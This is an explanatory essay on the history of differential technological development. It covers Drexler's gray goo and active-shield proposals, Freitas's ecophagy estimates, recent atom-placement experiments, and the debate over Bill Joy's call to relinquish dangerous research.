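# Active shields, relinquishment and the origins of differential technological development

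## Self-replicating machines and the choices Drexler saw in 1986

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Two earlier proposals addressed one of the dangers he had in mind, machines that copy themselves. The American engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), wanted to gain time to build automated defences, which he called active shields. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that people should give up certain research altogether.

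Drexler's book came first, and much of the later argument uses its vocabulary. It was published in the spring of 1986, when Drexler also co-founded the Foresight Institute to advance the book's theme.

### Assemblers, replicators and gray goo

Drexler observed that chipping flint and making computer chips both move atoms in bulk, trillions at a time. Molecular technology would instead put individual atoms and molecules where an engineer wants them. Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already join amino acids in an order set by a strand of RNA. Drexler took them as proof that molecular machines can follow a program and build complex molecules. He expected engineers to start with proteins, use them to make sturdier machines, and then build assemblers, molecular machines that make things by positioning atoms or molecules under program control. He thought assemblers could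 make almost anything that the laws of nature allow, whereas ribosomes make only proteins.

A replicator is a machine or organism that can make copies of itself. Bacteria are replicators. So is an assembler that has the instructions and materials for making another assembler, and Drexler's first interest in such machines was economic, because one assembler working alone handles far too few atoms to make anything a person could hold. He gave the example of a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and the population then doubles every 1,000 seconds:

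N(t) = 2^(t/1000), with t in seconds.

In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one replicator into more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if the raw materials had not run out long before.

Gray goo is the scenario in which uncontrolled replicators spread and destroy the biosphere. Drexler took it seriously because assemblers could use better components than cells do, and early transistor computers had beaten the best vacuum-tube computers for the same reason. Artificial "plants" with efficient solar cells might crowd out real plants and leave nothing edible. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything might reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He remarked that such machines need not be gray or gooey, and that they could outcompete living things while being less interesting than crabgrass.

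Drexler did not think accidents with replicators were inevitable. Engineers could make useful replicators harmless by designing them to depend on specially prepared materials. He worried more about deliberate use, because a state with replicators and advanced AI might be able to seize a territory and govern it, while a bomb can only destroy.

Within six years Drexler had changed the design. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed desktop-sized factories. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) wrote that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines, since these factories would be simpler and more efficient. He blamed a misreading of the 1986 book for the popular belief in swarms that inevitably run amok. The new design makes an accident much less likely because ordinary manufacturing no longer uses free-floating replicators, but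 it does nothing to stop a government or group that wants a replicator as a weapon.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler. Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues (2026), in *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, report little success in building the kind of working nanomachines Drexler imagined. They contrast this with biology, where self-replicating machines smaller than a micrometre are common.

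The nearest experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have advocated molecular manufacturing for decades. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally brings a sharp tip close to a surface and senses the atoms there through a tiny electric current. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this arrangement. They scattered tall molecules over a silicon surface and lowered a flat-ended silicon probe towards them, so that each molecule served as a tip for imaging the probe and could also react with it. In 27 of 28 trials, a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe moved to a molecule with a reactive end when the researchers brought the two close enough, with no voltage between the probe and the surface.

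The same company has since begun to add material. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed carbon atoms two at a time at prepared sites, at four degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms, and they also lengthened some pairs into chains of four. Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. The process is harder to control on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) could aim for a specific arrangement for at most about five steps with their general-purpose molecule. A different molecule, designed to remove silicon atoms, did so in all 163 test interactions, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

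These results are far from a replicator of a billion atoms. Cowie and colleagues succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts to place a single pair, about 93%. If every step had that success rate and one failure ruined the product, a sequence of 100 placements would succeed about once in 920 tries. Each molecule also delivers its carbon only once, and the operators then move the probe to a fresh one. No part of the apparatus copies itself.

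Drexler expected engineers to start with proteins, but that route is also incomplete. Researchers can design single proteins but cannot yet direct trillions of them to organise into a usable material, which is the starting point for *universal fabricators*, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Gray goo therefore remains hypothetical forty years after the book, although researchers can now mechanically place chosen atoms, as Drexler's proposal requires, on a very small scale.

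### Why he expected offence to come first

Drexler called whoever first develops assemblers the "leading force", and he presumed that a government or group of governments would control it. He addressed his advice to that force and based it on the claim that dangerous replicators are far simpler to design than systems that stop them, as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

Drexler thought that an adequate defence would need assembler-built parts, so nobody could deploy one before assemblers existed. Once assemblers exist, someone can also use them to build a dangerous replicator. This is easier than building the defence so, other things being equal, the replicator is finished first. The result is a period of vulnerability between the arrival of the dangerous technology and the deployment of an adequate defence.

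The comparison with biology supports this only when the attacker's design is unknown, which is the case Drexler had in mind. The defender's task is then much harder than the attacker's. An immune system is complicated because it has to deal with microbes the body has never met while sparing the body's own cells. Against a known microbe, something as crude as boiling water may work, so it is less clear that the defender's task is harder.

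Concluding that the easier technology will arrive earlier also requires an assumption about effort, since a hard project with thousands of engineers may finish before an easy one that nobody is pursuing. Drexler allowed for this, and urged the leading force to design its defences on computers before the tools to build them existed, which he called design-ahead. He still doubted that even vigorous preparation could remove the dangerous interval.

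### Ways of stopping the research

In chapter 12, Drexler asked what anyone could do about that interval. He wrote during the Cold War, for readers in the Western democracies. He thought these countries were ahead in computer software and biotechnology, and so together made up the leading force. He applied his analysis to both AI and nanotechnology because he expected each to give its owners a decisive advantage.

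Personal restraint was the easiest strategy to dismiss because, in a diverse world, others will carry on the dangerous work that some researchers decline to do.

Drexler thought local bans would be worse than useless. He argued that a popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so its greatest success would be to let a more repressive state take the lead. He granted that unilateral nuclear disarmament makes some sense, because nuclear weapons cannot occupy a country and its population can keep resisting, but he thought resistance would be hopeless against a state armed with replicators or advanced AI. He added that campaigns for local bans would use up activists' energy and turn worried researchers, who might have been their allies, into opponents.

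Later events offer a weak test of this argument. According to Drexler in 2006, molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade, and the organisers of the government's nanotechnology programme spent nothing on it. They wanted to dispel false hopes and fears, but the effect was close to that of a local ban. No repressive state took the lead. However, no one else was close to building an assembler either, so we can learn little from the episode about a ban imposed when the technology is almost ready. It suggests that the danger of stopping depends on how close rivals are, a factor missing from Drexler's argument.

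A verifiable worldwide ban would avoid the problem of rivals, and Drexler thought one might have a chance with nuclear weapons. He gave two reasons why a ban would be harder for nanotechnology and AI. First, nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, so negotiators can define what they are banning. Second, biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small steps, as computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits, so there is no natural place to stop. The Ottawa experiments illustrate the difficulty, because it is hard to say which paper in that series a treaty should have forbidden. Barrera and colleagues present their method as an extension of microscope work that has already produced single-atom transistors and quantum gates, and Cowie and colleagues, who had Canadian government funding, offer theirs as a foundation for better electronics.

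His other reason was the difficulty of inspection. Reactors and weapons systems are large, so even inspectors who miss some can limit the size of a secret force. Replicators are microscopic and software is intangible, so Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that a small laboratory, or in the long run a hacker in a basement, was not about to make the decisive breakthrough. Self-copying makes the problem worse, because a cheat who hides one working replicator can have billions within a day. He judged a worldwide ban almost impossible to negotiate or enforce, though he thought other kinds of international agreement could make development safer.

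Suppressing the technology by force would run into the same problem of inspection. Threats would not be enough, so one power would have to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed enemies. The conqueror would then have to give up the technology too and monitor the entire world indefinitely. If it ever failed, the threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to work on defences.

### Ways of going ahead

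Drexler also doubted the opposite course, an all-out effort by one side. The democracies could not keep a project of that size secret, since too many people would work on it for too many years. Soviet leaders would learn of it, fear a decisive weapon, and perhaps attack while they still could. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead while adopting policies that plainly threatened no one.

Drexler considered whether the balance of power that had kept a certain peace for four decades might continue. The nuclear balance had survived technological lags of several years, but he thought a lag of one day could be fatal with fast replicators or advanced AI. In his example, replicators double in number every 1,000 seconds, so a one-day lead allows 86 doublings.

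Drexler discussed cooperative development with the Soviet Union at greater length and with more sympathy. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Engineers on both sides share mathematics and diagrams, whereas arms negotiators quarrel over the meaning of words, and a joint project gives each side's institutions something to build. He also observed that verifying an arms treaty on these technologies would require experts from each side to work constantly inside the other's laboratories, which would itself be close to cooperation. But he objected that equal strength does not bring stability, since two gunmen with their weapons drawn are evenly matched and the one who fires first wins. Cooperation between two blocs would also fail to address the risks from other countries, hobbyists and accidents.

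### Selective delay

Drexler concluded that every strategy for halting research would fail, but he still saw a use for opposition. He wanted opponents to seek "selective, intelligently targeted delay", postponing particular dangerous advances until defences were ready. He wrote that pressure from alert activists would be essential, but that it should guide advance rather than halt it.

Selective delay requires less than a ban, because it only has to last until the defence is in place, whereas a ban fails whenever anyone breaks it, even decades later. If the leading force is far enough ahead, it can also postpone a dangerous step on its own, without a treaty. But there is still no clear line at which to stop. If biochemistry passes into nanotechnology by small and useful steps, someone has to decide which steps are dangerous, and will face the same researchers, companies and patients who would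 resist a ban. If the leading force overestimates its lead, each month of delay would also help a rival.

Drexler thought the strategies he had rejected (personal restraint, local action, international agreement, unilateral strength and cooperation) could all still help if they served one project, building active shields. The case for delay depends on whether such shields can work.

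## Active shields and the Foresight Institute debate

An active shield is an automated defence that detects and stops attacks without threatening anyone. Drexler chose the name to distinguish it from a fixed wall, which only obstructs attackers. He compared the shield's machines to white blood cells, except that they would fight dangerous replicators of every kind as well as bacteria and viruses.

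Machines that can hunt down replicators might also make good weapons, so Drexler had to explain what would keep a shield harmless. His example was a space-based defence against nuclear missiles, designed so that it could fire only at mass launches and could not tell one side's missiles from the other's. Neither side could use it to cover its own attack, because it would shoot down the attacker's missiles too. Its effects could still be uneven. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly to offset larger Soviet conventional forces, so it would have lost more than the Soviet Union if no missile could get through.

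### Buying time

Because a shield would need assemblers, Drexler wanted the leading force to keep replicators under control while it developed the defence. The force would first isolate the replicators behind physical barriers. It could then release limited assemblers, which make particular products but cannot copy themselves freely. This would give the public many of the benefits and other groups less reason to develop unrestricted assemblers.

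Researchers would need more freedom than this, so Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a tiny workspace that lets out information but no atoms. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, explains why it might be practical. A cubic micron has room for millions of molecular components, so a few cubic microns would make a large laboratory. A wall one centimetre thick around a micron-sized device is proportionally like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity would be enough to incinerate the device.

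The leading force would also keep secret how it had made the first assemblers. This secrecy matters because a researcher could design a dangerous replicator in a sealed laboratory and leave with the blueprint. The blueprint is harmless only while nobody outside has an unrestricted assembler that could build the replicator.

In *Regulating Nanotechnology Development*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course paper, David Forrest (1989) turned the plan into a timetable for regulators. Experts would write safety standards before anyone had an assembler. Once assemblers existed, inspectors would work inside the main research centres and guards would protect the machines from theft, which worried Forrest more than accidental escape. When sealed laboratories became available, anyone could experiment in them, but only a few heavily guarded facilities could turn an approved design into a product.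 Regulators could lift most controls after the shield was in place. Forrest noted that the guarded facilities would immediately have a monopoly because they would make most goods more cheaply than any existing factory, and he suggested running them as regulated public utilities.

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit meant regulation to be temporary, because they assumed that someone would eventually evade the rules and build new weapons. They wrote that the chief purpose of regulation was to buy time for protective systems, which they called by far the greatest challenge in their book.

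### Whether a shield could work

The leading force would develop the shield by running both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories. Automated engineering systems would design attackers and defenders and set them against each other until the defence reliably won. Drexler cited as a precedent EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had designed winning fleets for a war game. The laboratory contests would expose many weaknesses without endangering anyone, but they would test the defence only against attackers designed by the leading force's own systems.

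Drexler offered immune systems as evidence that defence against replicators is possible. They do show this, but natural microbes are easier to defend against than designed weapons. Most need living hosts to spread, which limits how deadly they can be, and a species can survive an epidemic that kills many of its members. A weapon could be designed to spread without living hosts and to leave no survivors.

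He also thought defenders would have practical advantages. On home ground, they could put machines in place beforehand and supply them openly, whereas attackers would have to gather energy and materials in secret. This argument is good when the attacker is a small group hiding in a country that has a shield, but much weaker when the attacker is another state, which can build up its forces on its own territory.

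Finally, he argued that if automated systems did engineering a million times faster than people, a leading force could do a million years' worth of work in one year, and no rival starting later could catch up. But the advantage would go to whoever was ahead. At that speed, a force that thought it was leading but was actually one day behind would have thousands of years of work to make up.

Even a successful shield could allow some damage. Forrest distinguished fine-grained shields, with perhaps several defensive machines in every cubic micron of matter on Earth, from coarse-grained ones. A fine-grained shield is expensive but destroys replicators before they have multiplied much. A coarse-grained one is cheaper to build, but replicators do more local damage and the shield has to destroy more of them. Forrest thought the right balance would depend partly on how much surveillance people were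 willing to accept.

### The trustworthy leader

Under the plan, the leading force decides who may use assemblers, what rules the shield enforces and when the restrictions end. Everyone else has to trust that it has not given its defensive machines other abilities. Outsiders could check this by inspecting the designs, but the leading force has a strong reason to refuse, because it relies on secrecy to keep its lead.

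Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit described how the plan could fail. In one scenario, Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. Europe and the United States follow, also in secret. All are formal or informal allies, but military planners on every side keep finding ways for the most advanced power to strike safely before its opponents can respond. Defences seem "possible in principle, but not in time".

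The physicist Mark Gubrud focused on this danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for the institute's fifth nanotechnology conference. He doubted that there would be a leading force in Drexler's sense, and expected several powers to build assemblers at about the same time. The earlier a country tries to build them, the more the project costs, so even a huge effort would put it at most a few years ahead. Nuclear weapons would still deter attack during those years, and the leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to disarm a rival that had not provoked them.

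He then argued that these powers could not keep a stable peace. If their manufacturing systems copied themselves every fifteen minutes, a country that started four hours late would be 16 doublings behind, a disadvantage of about 65,000 to one. No country could safely wait to see whether a rival's build-up was serious. The race would slow only when both sides began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within a day.

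Gubrud thought the danger would continue after that, particularly at sea and in space, where no border separates the two forces. As the machines multiply, opposing machines get closer together and need less time to hit each other. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before a warning spread through it.

He also challenged the idea that a defence need not threaten anyone. Assemblers could quickly dig deep shelters for a whole population and produce interceptors in almost any number. Together these might let a country survive a nuclear war, which would alarm its rivals because they could no longer deter it. The same objection applies to an active shield that one country controls, even if the shield can only defend.

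Drexler and Gubrud agreed that replicators make small leads decisive. Drexler concluded that the right side must lead, and Gubrud that states must reach an agreement before the race starts. Gubrud proposed that states ban weapons in orbit and open their territory to monitoring, which could at least show that nobody was mass-producing weapons. In the long run he wanted a single international security system. He admitted that a serious crisis could break a weak agreement, and Drexler's doubts about inspection also apply to Gubrud's monitoring proposal.

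### Freitas's estimates

Whether a defence can work in time depends on how fast replicators spread and how soon someone notices them. Robert Freitas, one of the researchers now at the Ottawa company, tried to calculate both in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). The paper uses "ecophagy", the eating of the environment, as a more exact name for the gray goo scenario.

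He estimated that the smallest replicator able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If every new part goes to work immediately, a population with starting mass M₀ and copying time τ grows as:

M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ).

One such replicator weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. The carbon in all living things could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators, which is e⁷⁶ times as much. The conversion would therefore take 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

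The replicators would also have to reach their food. Wind blowing at ten metres per second would take about a month to carry them across the Earth from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places. The two-hour catastrophe therefore requires an attacker who can first distribute replicators around the world, and a laboratory accident would be much slower.

Heat gives the defenders their main chance of detecting replicators. Freitas assumed that replicators release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they build. If they grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he took as close to the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to detect. This result depends heavily on the energy figure, and Drexler had suggested that a very efficient process might release as little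 as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that figure, Freitas's model allows the final doubling in about 14 hours at the same temperature. Freitas replied that no known design could achieve this, least of all one that has to digest everything from wood to bacteria.

Airborne replicators would leave defenders the least time to respond. Freitas imagined particles about half a micron across, powered by sunlight and built almost entirely from gases in the atmosphere. They could block out the Sun two days after the release of a single one. Defenders who detected them when they blocked 1% of sunlight would have about 3.5 hours before the sky went dark. In his basic plan, defenders would launch 88 kg of robots carrying fine nets from each of a million sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the first sweep was over. Freitas argued that the defenders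 could still win, because the particles would stop multiplying exponentially when they ran short of light. He also thought that much more netting could cut the sweep to 15 minutes.

Freitas preferred defensive robots that do not copy themselves, which avoids one obvious danger. They can hold a population of replicators constant if

M_defence ≥ (t_destroy/τ) × M_attack,

where t_destroy is the time one robot takes to find and disable one replicator. If this takes ten seconds and the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. They would have to manufacture it in advance, however, and this is possible only for someone who already has molecular manufacturing.

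To catch attackers that multiply unnoticed before doing any damage, Freitas proposed checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. He calculated that this would take around 10²¹ microscopic robots. They would fit into 1,000 cubic metres and use about ten gigawatts, a small fraction of the world's power supply.

The programmer Hal Finney reviewed the paper within days. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities. But he pointed out that a system to inspect every cell would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone had built it. He objected that Freitas had matched these sophisticated defenders against attackers less efficient than green plants. Robert Bradbury (2000), in a reply, disagreed strongly,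 because existing sensors could detect very small hot spots. Bradbury was right that detection need not wait for nanotechnology, and Freitas had recommended starting with infrared satellites. But satellites cannot remove the goo they find, so Finney's objection still holds for the robots that would have to do this. His objection is a version of Drexler's reason for expecting offence to come first.

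### Autoimmune disease

Bill Joy raised a different objection to the shield in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He argued that a planetary shield would be extremely dangerous because nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes mistakes the body's own cells for invaders. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote him as calling a defence like Freitas's "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

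The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease. A person without one would die within weeks unless doctors went to extraordinary lengths to isolate them. Kurzweil concluded that the possibility of autoimmune reactions is not a good enough reason to do without a shield.

His reply shows that a dangerous defence can be worth having, but it assumes that the threat is already as constant as infection is for the human body. If nobody has built a free-living replicator, a shield adds a danger before there is anything to defend against. The stakes are also higher. Autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, and evolution has tested immune systems on countless individuals, but the first full-scale test of a shield would take place in the only biosphere we have. Freitas's robots reduce the danger because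 they cannot multiply, though enough of them could still do serious harm if they attacked the wrong targets.

### Doing without free replicators

A shield would have fewer threats to counter if engineers never built machines that could survive outside a factory. The Foresight Institute worked towards this with voluntary rules, which began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler, Merkle and Peterson took part. The institute announced the first public version in June 2000.

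The central rule in version 3.7 of the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology* (2000) is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines list several ways to ensure this. A designer can make a replicator depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions from an external transmitter. Designers should also encrypt the blueprint inside each machine, so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and no mutant can work.

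The participants did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This argument also counts against the guidelines, since anyone prepared to break a treaty can ignore a voluntary code. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers be required to carry insurance.

Freitas and Merkle report that the guidelines helped shape a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2003. The bill called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and defensive technologies, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

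In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, returned to Drexler's argument that factories make free replicators unnecessary. They noted that the machinery in such factories need not be able to move about or use natural resources. They accepted that someone could still build a free replicator, "with great difficulty and little incentive", but considered other weapons a greater problem because they would be easier to make and would attract more investment.

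Freitas and Merkle also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. Freitas had called for a similar moratorium in 2000. A ban this narrow avoids the problem of separating dangerous technology from useful technology, because manufacturers don't need such machines, but inspection would be as hard as before. Freitas and Merkle expected some people to break any ban, so they wanted monitoring and defences as well.

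### A shield with no single leader

The institute returned to active shields in the 2020s, with a different view of who should run them. In *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the Foresight Institute still expects cheap technology to let small groups cause enormous destruction. But it sees a second danger in any world authority powerful enough to stop them. Such an authority would attract people who want to misuse its power, and if it failed, nobody would be left to correct it. The institute therefore drops Drexler's single leading force and proposes a "multipolar" shield, in which several parties each run a part.

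These parts would watch one another as well as everyone else. If one of them used force illegitimately, the others would combine to shut it down. This works only if the rest are stronger than the rogue part and do not join it, so the design relies on a balance of power instead of trust in one leader.

The surveillance would have to reach molecular machines in small laboratories, and perhaps in people's homes. To limit abuse, the institute wants sensors that encrypt their data and reveal only what meets criteria agreed in advance. The model is a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. The institute concedes that the parts of a shield would find it harder to police each other's surveillance than each other's use of force, because they can see an attack but may never notice that one of them has leaked private information.

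ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency, is a discouraging precedent. It would have kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause, but the agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. A state that can build a restrained shield can usually build an unrestrained one too, and the institute has no method for making the United States or China prefer the restrained one.

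It also does not solve the problem that Gubrud raised. All the parties would have to deploy their parts simultaneously, because a country that expected a rival to finish first might attack before the rival did. The institute says it has "no simple answer" to this, and admits it greatly fears that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It still wants people to try, because it expects automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway, and believes that without such an attempt these systems would have no internal controls.

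## Joy's case for relinquishment and the replies to it

Relinquishment means giving up the development of technologies that people judge too dangerous, including some of the research behind them. Bill Joy was an unlikely advocate for it, since in 2000 he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. He had led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix, and had later worked on microprocessors and the programming language Java. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, is partly about how he came to the subject.

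Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and found it soothing, because if nanotechnology was going to solve so many problems, he did not need to stay up all night solving them himself. In October 1989 he told the audience at the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethical questions. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if ever, and he went back to software.

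In the autumn of 1998 Joy met Ray Kurzweil at a conference and heard him argue that intelligent robots might soon be possible. The following summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its warnings. Some of Drexler's safeguards now struck him as naive.

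### The argument

Joy spread his argument over a long and personal essay. Put in order, it runs:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so a single release can do enormous damage.
2. These technologies require knowledge, and no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups and even individuals will be able to misuse them.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, under competitive pressure to continue.
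4. People cannot escape the danger by moving into space.
5. Defensive shields would come too late, and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat.
6. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic course.

Joy contrasted the new technologies with nuclear weapons, which for a long time required scarce materials and secret information. He called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and did not think it required malice. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000, he said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that led to an unforeseen disaster.

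Joy quickly dismissed escaping into space. Most people would have to stay behind, and the settlers might take their problems with them. The plan he had in mind also relied on self-replicating probes, the kind of machine he wanted to avoid.

Besides fearing that shields would attack the biosphere, Joy told Walker that defence has to be perfect, since it must stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen before. Defence against most epidemics does not have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, a fully effective vaccine stops the spread once it protects more than 1 − 1/R of the population, or two thirds when R is 3. Perfection is necessary only against something that could destroy everything from one surviving copy, as gray goo might.

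The larger weakness is that Joy arrived at relinquishment by rejecting the alternatives. He dismissed shields as late and unreliable, but a ban can be both as well. If small groups need only knowledge to use these technologies, they are hard to inspect as well as hard to defend against. Joy proposed acting before the knowledge exists, because ideas "can't be put back in a box". He thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years, but 26 years later nobody has made it. The delay leaves more time both for a ban and for the defences he had ruled out.

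### What he wanted people to give up

Joy proposed restricting technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than banning a device, because it restricts what researchers may find out.

Joy thought enforcing relinquishment would require a system like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", with checks on computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal much of what they were doing, so he wanted new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

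Joy did not oppose technology in general. He thought golden rice, which is genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care when moving genes between species. His main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would use it to make a plague.

Joy never specified which knowledge was too dangerous, and the example of golden rice makes it hard to guess, because methods for moving genes can improve a crop or make a pathogen more dangerous. In Reiss's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), an interview for *Wired*, Joy said that including solutions would have made his essay less striking. He had since written a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them.

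### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment can work was the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, which President Richard Nixon announced in 1969. According to Joy, the United States gave them up because they would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so developing them would eventually help terrorists and hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the American policy into an international ban.

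The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept developing the weapons in secret. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* also mentions a secret South African programme in the 1980s. Soviet cheating does not show that the American decision was wrong, because if the main danger of inventing a weapon is that others will copy it, a country may be safer without it whatever its rivals do. But Joy needed a precedent for stopping everyone, since one self-copying organism or machine might be enough to cause a catastrophe. This ban failed to stop a superpower, and small groups would have much smaller programmes to hide.

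The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its failure does not prove that a verified ban would fail. Negotiators tried to add inspections, but the attempt collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect companies' confidential information. Joy had predicted resistance on these grounds. That concern helped block inspections for a weapons ban, which ought to be easier to accept than a ban on commercial research.

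The convention also hardly restricts medicine, because it prohibits work on germs as weapons but permits it for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. Joy admitted that his three technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". His precedent therefore supports a ban on designing replicators as weapons much better than a ban on research with civilian uses. But a weapons ban would not address careless business ventures, which worried him more.

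Joy used nuclear weapons as an example of failed relinquishment. American physicists began work on the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, but they continued after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United States proposed handing control of the technology to an international agency, but the plan soon failed. Joy concluded that people must stop early, before a project becomes hard to stop. The same history suggests that governments will not give up a powerful technology while they distrust their rivals, which was one of Drexler's reasons for rejecting a ban.

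### Society as a brake

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, and Paul Duguid argued that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They called this tunnel vision and compared it with a 1940 forecast by the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted that uranium would soon power homes and cars. Langer took the engineering for granted and did not foresee the costs, protests and regulations that would hold nuclear power back.

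Their best recent example was genetically modified food. The industry had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then European campaigners won legal restrictions, Indian protesters attacked seed companies and consumers turned against the products. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licences for StarLink, a modified corn, while dealing with crops that StarLink had contaminated was costing it hundreds of millions.

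Joy could reply that these pressures work on companies that need customers but would not deter someone who wanted to cause a plague. StarLink also spread into other crops before the company paid for it, and society can safely learn from such mistakes only when they are reversible.

Brown and Duguid also argued that replication depends on surroundings. They cited Ralph Merkle, who had written that artificial replicators function in carefully controlled environments, and that designing one to work even there is difficult enough. People could therefore control the machines by controlling their environment. This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden gray goo accident, but it is less reassuring about engineered viruses, because natural viruses already spread well among people. Brown and Duguid answered that people can organise against an epidemic, as they have with sanitation and public health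 rules.

Their confidence about the limits of robots now looks misplaced. They expected conversation and common sense to remain beyond machines for a long time, and cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000 in which respondents rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. AI systems now converse fluently and do a great deal of skilled work.

Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions, like those governments created to manage nuclear energy. They described Joy's remedy mainly as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work. This overlooks the inspections he proposed, and a treaty with inspectors is also an institution. Their real disagreement with Joy was about time. Joy told Walker that technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture, while Brown and Duguid thought the most dangerous machines were far enough away for society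 to prepare.

### Broad and narrow relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the danger and said he often defended it against sceptics, but he disagreed about how much to give up. Broad relinquishment means abandoning a whole field, such as nanotechnology, while narrow relinquishment, which Kurzweil called "fine-grained", means giving up only particular dangerous things within a field.

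Kurzweil thought a broad ban would be cruel to people with cancer and other diseases that new technology might cure. He also thought it would be impractical, because nanotechnology results from miniaturisation throughout industry and has no central project that a government could close. If governments tried anyway, research would go underground, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

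The last argument depends on how much a secret group can do. A small laboratory might be able to modify a virus, but the first assembler may require years of work by many specialists with expensive instruments. Even if some people ignored a ban, it could greatly slow a project of that size.

As a narrow alternative to Joy's proposal, Kurzweil endorsed the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own instructions for copying. Replicators would then have to receive those instructions from an external transmitter, which the institute's guidelines had listed as an option. Kurzweil wanted regulation, surveillance and technological defences as well.

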